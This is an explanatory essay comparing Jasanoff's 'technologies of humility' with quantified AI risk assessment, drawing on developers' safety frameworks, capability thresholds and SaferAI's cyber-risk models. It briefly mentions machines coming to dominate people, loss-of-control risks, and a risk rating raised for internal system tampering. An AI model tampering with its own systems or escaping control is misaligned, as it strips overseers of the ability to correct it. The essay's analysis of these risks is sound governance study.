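# Technologies of humility and quantified risk assessment in AI governance

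## What Jasanoff proposed and the methods it answered

Technologies of humility are methods and institutional habits for dealing openly with what people cannot predict or control about a technology. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, set out the idea in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), an essay in the journal *Minerva*. She criticized how governments manage technology through predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she calls "technologies of hubris".

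The essay is relevant to AI governance because many of the people who build and study advanced AI systems now use predictive methods. They forecast what future models will be able to do and test current ones for dangerous abilities. Some also practise quantified risk assessment, which means estimating in numbers how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Jasanoff wrote long before any of this, with chemicals, nuclear plants and genetically modified crops in mind. How much of her criticism applies to AI depends on exactly what she claimed, and she criticises prediction less harshly than the word "hubris" suggests.

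Jasanoff trained in law and describes herself as a sociologist of knowledge, according to the Social Science Bites podcast interview *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies* (2022). Her field, science and technology studies (STS), examines how science, technology and society shape one another. STS merged two lines of research, according to *What is STS?* by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. One is the study of science as a social institution, which covers questions such as what makes a scientific fact credible. The other is the study of technology's effects and control, including how societies should measure risks and set safety standards.

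Jasanoff combines both lines in the 2003 essay, where she treats a risk assessment as something people make, with their choices built into it. For example, a committee that advises on toxic air pollution may first have to define the "maximally-exposed person". Measurement alone cannot settle who that is, because the definition is partly a technical matter and partly a decision about whom to protect.

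### Three limits of predictive methods

Jasanoff opens with a list of disasters, including the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl and mad cow disease. She reads them as signs that the ability to build vast technical systems had exceeded the ability to predict and control them. The list cannot show how often prediction fails, because it leaves out the plants that ran safely, and Jasanoff gives no failure rate. Her case rests mainly on three faults she finds in the methods themselves.

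Jasanoff uses the phrase "peripheral blindness" for the neglect of uncertainty in predictive methods. She argues that analysts work on what they can specify, so a well-defined, short-term hazard gets more attention than a vague, long-term one. Technical rigour makes the problem worse, because readers of a rigorous analysis assume that it covers every risk.

These methods also pre-empt political debate by keeping value judgments inside the analysis, where they go unchallenged. People whose objections do not fit the vocabulary of the assessment struggle to get a hearing, even when those objections are legitimate. Experts decide which questions belong to "objective" analysis, and the public rarely gets to review their decisions.

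Finally, these methods cannot absorb challenges from outside their own assumptions. One of Jasanoff's examples is toxicity testing. Toxicologists had refined their techniques for years, but the tests still rested on the assumption that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. In ordinary life people are exposed to many chemicals together over long periods, and the chemicals can interact. Analysts tended to leave this out as too messy, and what they left out then looked irrelevant to the decision. Her other example is Bhopal, where a factory of American design released methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands. The chemical industry afterward improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but it developed no new method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

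A defender of risk assessment could reply to the toxicity example by proposing to test mixtures, which would produce more and better predictions. This is a fair reply, and the essay does not rule it out. But someone must first notice that the assumption behind single-chemical tests is wrong and have the standing to get it changed, and refining those tests accomplishes neither. Jasanoff complains that few governments have a regular procedure for revisiting their starting assumptions.

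### Framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning

Her remedy has four focal points, each with a plain question to put to any project that sets out to change society.

Jasanoff pairs framing with the question of what the project is for. She argues that if officials frame a problem too narrowly, their solution will be too narrow as well. For example, a programme that tests chemicals one at a time cannot produce knowledge about multiple exposures, however well its staff run it. She adds that believing that violence is genetic may discourage people from looking for social influences they could change. When the facts are uncertain, people will disagree about the right frame, often for a long time, and she wants the public to take part in that disagreement.

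The question behind vulnerability is "Who will be hurt?" Risk analysts already ask it, usually by sorting people into groups such as children, the genetically predisposed or the most heavily exposed. Jasanoff objects that these groupings rest on physical and biological indicators. In her view, they hide differences within each group and leave out history, place and social connections, which may determine how well a person copes with harm. She wants people to help analyse their own vulnerability, partly because they know things about it that the analyst does not.

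The essay's best illustration of distribution, or who benefits, is a dispute over sterile seeds. In 1998 a small American company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers could not save them for replanting. Rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique "Terminator" after the film and campaigned against it worldwide until Monsanto backed down, when the product was still years from market. As Jasanoff tells it, activists did the technology assessment because no official body had asked who stood to gain and who would lose. She is sceptical that ethics committees fill this gap, since governments often bring them in at the end to reassure the public. She cites few official efforts to address the question. Europe briefly debated a socio-economic test for biotechnology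 and dropped it, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995.

Jasanoff doubts the assumption, common among theorists of institutional learning, that a correct lesson exists and the only issue is whether people will accept it. Historians still disagree about why particular regimes fell, and policy-makers are no better placed to trace a failure to a single cause. People in power and people on the margins may also see the origins of a problem differently. She therefore proposes that societies find ways to reflect together on what happened and compare the competing explanations, without expecting to settle on one.

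This is the vaguest of the four. The essay gives no procedure for such reflection and no test of whether it has worked, as Jasanoff acknowledges. She calls her focal points "pebbles thrown into a pond" and concedes that they may not be enough to drive serious institutional change.

### A complement to prediction, and a warning about participation

Jasanoff writes in the essay that societies need technologies of humility "to complement the predictive approaches", and she repeats the point in her conclusion. A regulator could accept everything in the essay and keep calculating risks, provided it also opened the framing, values and gaps in its calculations to scrutiny. She does not say what to do when the two kinds of method support different decisions.

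The other passage concerns participation by the public, or by affected people, in decisions about a technology. The essay's subtitle is "Citizen Participation in Governing Science", and Jasanoff thinks open forums are necessary, but she lists several problems with them. People may lack the knowledge or money to use them, or may arrive too late to propose an alternative to the default option. A one-off event such as a consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens questions experts, may have no lasting influence. Even timely participation can harden a dispute, because transparency gives each side material to undermine the other's position.

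Her example is the Shelby Amendment, a 1998 American law that required public access to the data behind publicly funded research. Senator Richard Shelby wanted the data from a Harvard study that supported strict limits on airborne particles, and Jasanoff reads the law as a way to challenge scientific findings on political grounds. She also warns about the opposite failure, in which officials invite the public to take part but hold the discussion in the language of risk assessment, so that nobody can question how the issue is framed. She claims that participation organised around the four focal points would lead to richer deliberation, but the essay does not test this.

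Jasanoff brought the argument to working scientists in 2007 with a one-page essay in *Nature* under the same title. "Science fixes our attention on the knowable", she wrote, in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Scientists need humility, says Harvard prof*. Policy-makers who face uncertainty ask for more research, but on most complex problems the research never produces the certainty they are waiting for.

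In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World* (2022), Jasanoff described a case from her own experience. Around twenty years earlier, the United States and other exporters of genetically modified crops had challenged European restrictions at the World Trade Organization, arguing that risk assessment had shown the crops to be safe. She and four other academics objected in a brief that this notion of risk was too narrow, because it ignored what happens when industrial farming displaces small-scale farming. By her account, the brief made no visible difference at the time. The European Union later let each member state decide whether to grow authorised crops. She believes the brief's principle prevailed in that decision, but does not claim that the brief caused it.

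In the lecture, Jasanoff also criticizes prediction more sharply, saying that officials give public facts "predictive loads that are too heavy for them to bear". She argues that citizens should spend less effort finding solutions and more choosing the questions. One question she mentions in passing is whether to trade some machine intelligence for more individual autonomy.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

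Jasanoff uses "unknown", "uncertain" and "ambiguous" fairly loosely. The science-policy researcher Andy Stirling draws the lines more firmly in *Keep It Complex* (2010), building on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. In this vocabulary:

- **Risk** is the case where analysts know the possible outcomes and can estimate the probability of each. Stirling's examples include airline safety statistics and the epidemiology of familiar diseases.
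- **Uncertainty** is the case where they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities.
- **Ignorance** is the case where the possible harms are themselves unknown. For years nobody had the ozone layer on a list of things that seemingly inert halogenated chemicals might damage.

Stirling adds ambiguity, where experts disagree about which outcomes or options matter. For example, one expert might ask what is safest and another whether a product is worse than what people already use, and they can reach different answers from the same data.

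Analysts can mistake uncertainty for risk. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, a mature field for this kind of work. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, but together their results spanned many orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have seen a risk estimate and missed the uncertainty visible across all 63.

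Bayesians do not accept this distinction. They hold that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, so one can always state a probability, even for an event with no track record. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, contrasts this view with that of other probability theorists, who answer that there may be no firm basis for confidence in the number. Both sides accept that an analyst can write down "3%", but they disagree about whether the figure should guide a decision when little evidence supports it. The same dispute arises whenever someone puts a probability on an AI catastrophe.

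Some ignorance is avoidable, which raises a separate difficulty. Jasanoff restated her case after COVID-19 in a 2021 forum in Boston Review, and Zeynep Pamuk replied in *The Contours of Ignorance*. Pamuk points out that the Global Health Security Index, a model of how ready countries were for a pandemic, had no variables for political polarisation, trust or income inequality. Its designers could have included them. Pamuk argues that calling for humility about such a gap can excuse experts for not knowing what they could have found out. This seems right, but it only qualifies Jasanoff's position, since she also asks for problems to be framed more widely.

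### The terms of AI risk management

People who work on AI risk usually define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, as engineers in older industries do. Four other terms also come up repeatedly.

A **risk model** is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with an estimate for each step where analysts can supply one. For a biological attack, the steps might include asking a chatbot for help, making a pathogen, and releasing it.

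A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or holding back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces one example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

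A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely it is that anyone will be harmed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, observes that developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

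## The case for technologies of humility in governing AI

Jasanoff has applied her ideas to digital technology in a short essay and to AI in a podcast, both for general audiences. Other writers have since made similar arguments in more detail, though most start from safety engineering or the sociology of knowledge.

### Jasanoff on digital technology and AI

In *We need technologies of humility*, an essay for the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, Jasanoff uses the payment app Venmo as an example. The app works out exactly what each diner owes, so friends stop buying rounds or lending each other money on trust. She thinks this convenience may undermine generosity. A risk analyst looking for injuries or financial losses would have no reason to record such an effect.

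She finds every usual control on technology useful but too weak on its own. Risk analysts try to reduce the damage a technology does but rarely ask why anyone needs it. Regulators tend to get involved only after the design phase. A few giant companies dominate markets such as biotechnology and steer innovation to protect their share. Ethics committees favour individual values like bodily integrity over collective ones like equality. She offers her four questions to supplement these controls, as she did in 2003.

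She discussed AI in a 2024 episode of the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Thinking* podcast. She said that people who talk about extinction seldom explain how it would happen, such as whether AI systems would seize nuclear arsenals or people would lose the capacity to think. It troubles her that promoters describe AI's benefits far more specifically.

This complaint applies more to the public debate than to developers' own documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking a capability closely only if it can identify a causal pathway from that capability to severe harm. The complaint is also surprising from a critic of prediction, because it amounts to a request for risk models.

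Her other complaint is that societies fund technological development but neglect monitoring and "brakes". She said Americans invested in industrial production long before they invested in managing its waste, and changed course only after disasters such as the contamination around nuclear weapons plants. She also recalled a discussion of nanotechnology at which someone asked whether bioethicists had ever told researchers to stop a line of work, and nobody could name a case.

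Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist on the same episode, thought the metaphor was too narrow because a safe driver also needs a clear view and a dashboard. He and Jasanoff agreed that close observation was needed, but Jasanoff wanted to know whose job it would be. Wattenberg also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT improved the work of less-skilled people most, which he thought might reduce inequality. Jasanoff replied that the result might equally mean ChatGPT can replace less-skilled jobs.

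AI developers do sometimes pause their own work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause was a real sacrifice for the company, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume.

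### Lessons from engineering disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have documented for decades. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They revisit several disasters from Jasanoff's 2003 list, including Challenger and Chernobyl, which she saw as failures to predict and control complex systems. Kroll and colleagues instead emphasize that people often knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act, contrary to the common view that such accidents are unforeseeable. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

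The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Officials should trust their forecasts less if nobody could have foreseen an accident. But if engineers did foresee it, they needed the power to stop the launch, and a less confident forecast would have changed little.

Kroll and colleagues also hold that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and managers, so the system can fail even when its parts work as designed. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version had important differences that nobody told pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety, because the score measures only the model, not the setting in which people use it.

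Their clearest AI example is a model that American healthcare providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed it because the error lay in their choice of what to measure, which Jasanoff would call a failure of framing.

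The paper's more technical criticism is that analysts often multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single cause, such as a rushed schedule, disables all three, the figure could be close to one in 100. Analysts can model shared causes that they know about, so this objection applies more to careless multiplication than to quantifying risk in general.

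Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal place in development, with protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise. A review step meant to build humility into a company could fail for the same reasons.

The paper is least convincing where it rejects questions about risk "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions. Astra's cyber abilities were a hypothetical risk until OpenAI tested the model, and anyone analysing the whole system would need to know about them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the opposing view to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. If Wiener was right, part of the danger comes from the machine itself,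 so lessons about organisations address only some of it.

### Who decides what safety means

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. Under this definition, work on the healthcare model would count as AI safety as much as work on bioweapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers and organisations in the field often think and talk in ways that conflict with this definition.

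One explanation for the narrower usage is social. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine this process in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, and later build language models at a company while still reading the network's forums. Funding also helped, notably from the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the community outlasted the exchange's bankruptcy.

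The study matters mainly for Jasanoff's point that it is hard to use methods to address challenges from outside their assumptions. If the same people choose the questions, fund the work and judge the answers, a mistaken assumption they share may last longer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths. None of this shows that the community's forecasts are wrong, since a close-knit group can be right and its critics have communities of their own.

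Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote about AI safety in *Science* in 2023. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* says they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for work that places AI's risks within the wider social systems around it. A workshop that Lazar co-organised looked more closely at who should take part. In its report on the workshop, Stanford Ethics in Society called community advocacy groups a notable omission from much AI safety work, but left open what precise role they should have.

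Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that critics of the AI safety community have blind spots too. They compare three manifesto-style texts, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen argues for accelerating technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts marginalised communities first. They conclude that each camp treats AI's path as predetermined. They also accuse some critical scholars of fatalism, for seeing AI's harms as so deep that governing it seems futile.

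The charge of fatalism is a reasonable warning, but the texts chosen as evidence support it poorly. By the analysis's own reading, DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject AI, and MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate its development. Neither position makes sense if the future is fixed. One text per camp is also too few to show what each camp believes.

These works have only loose ties to the 2003 essay. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Jasanoff for a different idea, her 2015 account of "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of a desirable future that institutions help to sustain. Kroll and colleagues build on safety researchers such as Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* Jasanoff (2003) also cites. Ahmed and colleagues use the concept of an epistemic culture, and Lazar's summary makes a related case without mentioning Jasanoff. Jasanoff herself asks the four questions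 about digital technology in the Rathenau essay, but does not work through a particular AI system there. The other authors support her diagnosis much more than her remedy.

### Four questions for one threshold

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a good place to try the remedy because OpenAI defines it fairly precisely. Such thresholds also matter beyond the companies that write them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

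The threshold concerns the extra help a model gives a novice in creating a known threat. OpenAI counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse before release, along with stronger security. Testers can gather evidence on how much a model helps, but Jasanoff's questions raise matters that such a test does not cover.

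Jasanoff's framing question is what the technology is for. OpenAI uses five criteria to choose the dangers it tracks most closely, and one is that it can measure the relevant capability. This comes close to what she called peripheral blindness, although OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria. Its threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The criteria do not cover whether the public needs this much biological skill in a general chatbot, or whether a restricted tool for laboratories would deliver most of the benefit. That alternative is worth considering, since OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the abilities behind scientific progress could also help people recreate biological threats.

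The wording also involves a value judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on an AI safety forum, points out that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million novices, that could mean 100 potential attackers or a million. Testers can estimate the share for a given model, but testing cannot determine which share should count. Like the choice of a "maximally-exposed person" in pollution rules, that depends on how much danger people are willing to accept.

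On vulnerability, OpenAI describes the attacker with some care but gives only a total number of victims. An outbreak would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce or where residents distrust health officials. For the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness but does not specify whose preparedness it means.

*The Lives of Others*, Alexandre White's reply to Jasanoff in Boston Review's pandemic forum, recounts an international conference on cholera in 1866. France proposed halting sea traffic from Arabian ports to keep pilgrims from carrying the disease to Egypt. Muslim delegates protested that stranded pilgrims would face a deadly desert crossing, but the measure passed. No epidemic came that year, and the ships kept sailing. Still, the conference had agreed to protect Europeans by putting other people in danger, and a count of cholera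 cases in Europe would not have shown this.

Distribution concerns who gains and who carries the risk. OpenAI earns money from its models and its customers get a capable assistant, while people who never use the models would share in the harm from an attack. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI consults outside experts, but all three bodies belong to the company. Safeguards also have winners and losers. Anthropic's record of changes to its framework includes a 2024 plan to adjust safeguards for partners it considers trustworthy and whose work it considers beneficial (Anthropic, 2026). A laboratory without that standing might have to work with a more restricted model.

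Developers do best on the learning question, how we can know. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for AI research required more subjective judgments than it would like. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

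Jasanoff would still ask who takes part in the learning, because a company that investigates its own unexpected results can choose the explanation that suits it. Anthropic has opened this process slightly. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the authority to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Asking the four questions therefore identifies some improvements to the threshold, such as a stated share of novices, and other issues that need separate decisions about access or preparedness. It does not determine how much help to a novice is too much.

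### Does humility tell a regulator what to decide?

Several replies in the Boston Review forum raise this objection. Zeynep Pamuk writes in hers that humility directs people to what they cannot do and does not help them choose among the things they can. Early COVID-19 models from Imperial College London and the University of Washington focused on short-term health outcomes and left out harms that researchers could have studied, such as delayed treatment for other diseases. Pamuk would rather have officials commit to expanding what they know.

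Jay Kaufman makes a harder objection in Boston Review's *Reaping What We Sow*. Taiwan and New Zealand controlled the virus much better than the United States, and Kaufman does not believe their officials succeeded by being humbler or less certain. Germany and Texas responded differently because they had different priorities. People who agreed on a measure of human thriving could still disagree about whether to raise the average or to keep anyone from falling below a minimum. Kaufman concludes that the United States needs a political movement and a better attitude will not be enough.

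In *Final Response*, Jasanoff answers that by humility she meant institutional mechanisms that bring memory, experience and concern for justice into policy, not a personal attitude. She agrees with Pamuk that people choose which knowledge to pursue, and argues that this is why officials must frame a problem correctly before they look for facts. In her account, officials during the pandemic kept trying to fill gaps in biological knowledge when what they lacked was political understanding.

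This answer addresses the complaint about attitudes, and it means that Jasanoff and Pamuk differ little, since both want officials to study what they had ignored. It does not resolve Kaufman's point about values. Suppose two officials have asked all four questions about a model that reaches OpenAI's biology threshold, and agree on every fact. One would release it because researchers could use it to find treatments, and the other would refuse because of a small chance of a pandemic. Jasanoff's approach would make their disagreement public and give the people at risk a part in resolving it, but they would still need a rule for deciding. A numerical risk threshold provides one, although the two officials would probably pick different numbers.

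## The case for quantified risk assessment of AI

A numerical limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk and compare it with the limit. Engineers have made such estimates for reactors and aircraft for decades, and some AI researchers want developers to do the same for AI systems.

### How analysts build a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It has six steps, which are easiest to follow with a cyberattack in mind:

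1. Choose a scenario. Nobody can model every possible attack, so analysts pick representative combinations of attacker, target and method, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against a small company.
2. Break the scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely a try is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Analysts then split the chance of success into the stages of the attack, such as getting into the network and running malicious code there.
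3. Estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. Records of past attacks help here.
4. Pick a measurable sign of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with that score.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall figure with a range around it.

The last step is mostly multiplication:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

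If an attack works only when several stages all succeed, analysts multiply the probabilities of the stages, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. If an attacker can get in by either of two independent routes, with probabilities of success p and q, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so two routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance. Experts usually supply ranges, so a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the overall probability, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall probability is.

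Here is an example with invented figures. Each year 100 groups attempt an attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. A new AI model that raises the success rate to 2% would add another $50 million a year.

Now suppose the experts are unsure about the doubling and think the multiplier could be anything from 1.1 to 5. The added loss then ranges from $5 million to $200 million. If a regulator tolerates at most $100 million a year in added losses, the AI model passes on the central estimate and fails on the high one. The regulator can still use this result to choose what to investigate next. The decision depends on whether the multiplier is above 3, so a test that can distinguish 2 from 4 is worth paying for.

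An average can also leave out differences between risks that people care about. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $50 billion disaster has the same expected cost as one $50 million theft every year, but few people would treat the two alike. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity. This lets them treat such risks differently, which may be why they do it. Many industries also use two limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and a company must keep reducing a risk between the two until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

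### Trying the method on real attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by top state agencies. Its indicators of AI ability are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 security specialists, nine of whom gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. The work was slow, with up to 50 estimates per person for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

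The results suggested that the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, but this is weak evidence that AI made attackers worse. The team traced the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the averages down. On ransomware, where the team could compare the two groups, human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right.

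A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's blog post about the project, suggested instead showing experts the AI model and asking them directly how much damage it will do. A person can take into account that attackers will try more often if attacks become profitable and that defenders will spend more if they keep losing money, while the SaferAI models treat the factors as independent. The commenter also thought that getting experts to agree on narrow questions could hide a large disagreement about how those questions fit together.

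SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single estimate of the total risk would not show where the risk comes from. It conceded that it did not know whether its simplified way of combining the answers cancels out the benefit of asking narrow questions. It hopes to run both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones. The objection resembles Jasanoff's point about framing, since whoever draws the diagram decides what the experts can disagree about. But the commenter could find the missing links because SaferAI had drawn the diagram and made it public.

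Estimating a harm in dollars may be too ambitious when nothing like it has happened before. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Assessors start from a systematic list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They must also record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

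Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the older technique fits AI poorly. An engineer can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do the same with a neural network. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

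### How much current practice is quantified

Developers' frameworks contain many numbers, but hardly any are probabilities of harm. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double its usual pace, plausibly because of automation. These numbers measure what a model can do and how fast AI is progressing. For weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not define "significantly".

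In November 2026, the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met its research threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. So a forecast can already trigger a capability threshold, even without a stated probability.

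Anthropic has said that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating in one category from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. An outsider cannot tell from those words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

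Other developers are no more numerical. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' rules on cyberattacks:

- OpenAI's "High" threshold, from April 2025, is about what a model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.
- Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, comes closest to a limit on risk. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the wording gives no figure for "severe".
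- Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category in February 2026, though it still tests for the ability.

One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Companies have a reason for setting vague thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls clear thresholds "inherently difficult" to set because defenders keep patching old weaknesses while new ones appear.

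Lawmakers have mostly put numbers on things other than risk itself. California's SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures describe severity, and the summary gives none for likelihood. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and Murray and colleagues say it emphasises systematic risk modelling. The EU's AI Act, which the code supplements, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power an even poorer stand-in for risk than capability.

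In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates were still unreliable. Developers have mostly followed only the last part of this advice, so outsiders cannot see why they set their thresholds where they did.

### Why defenders want numbers

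Defenders argue first that putting a number on a risk exposes the assumptions behind the estimate. OpenAI's biology threshold depends on the word "meaningful", and *Quantitative AI risk assessment* warns that a company can reinterpret such a word when a strict reading becomes inconvenient. A number is harder to reinterpret. If a model predicts that cyber losses will rise tenfold and they stay flat, anyone can see that something was wrong with the model.

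This check works well only for large effects. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central estimate, too little to notice in the totals. The choice of baseline also matters greatly. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of GovAI's figure, although the FBI's count covers far fewer victims and kinds of cost.

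Numbers also let people compare risks. American aviation rules require that failures preventing a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. If an AI company stated its own limits in lives or dollars, people could ask why it accepts more risk than an aircraft maker, or why it is stricter about biology than about hacking.

Numerical limits can partly account for who bears a risk, which Jasanoff thought predictive methods neglected. Koessler and colleagues point out that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Nuclear regulators have also consulted the public when setting limits. Someone still has to decide which groups count as vulnerable, but setting a separate limit for hospitals at least requires officials to consider patients.

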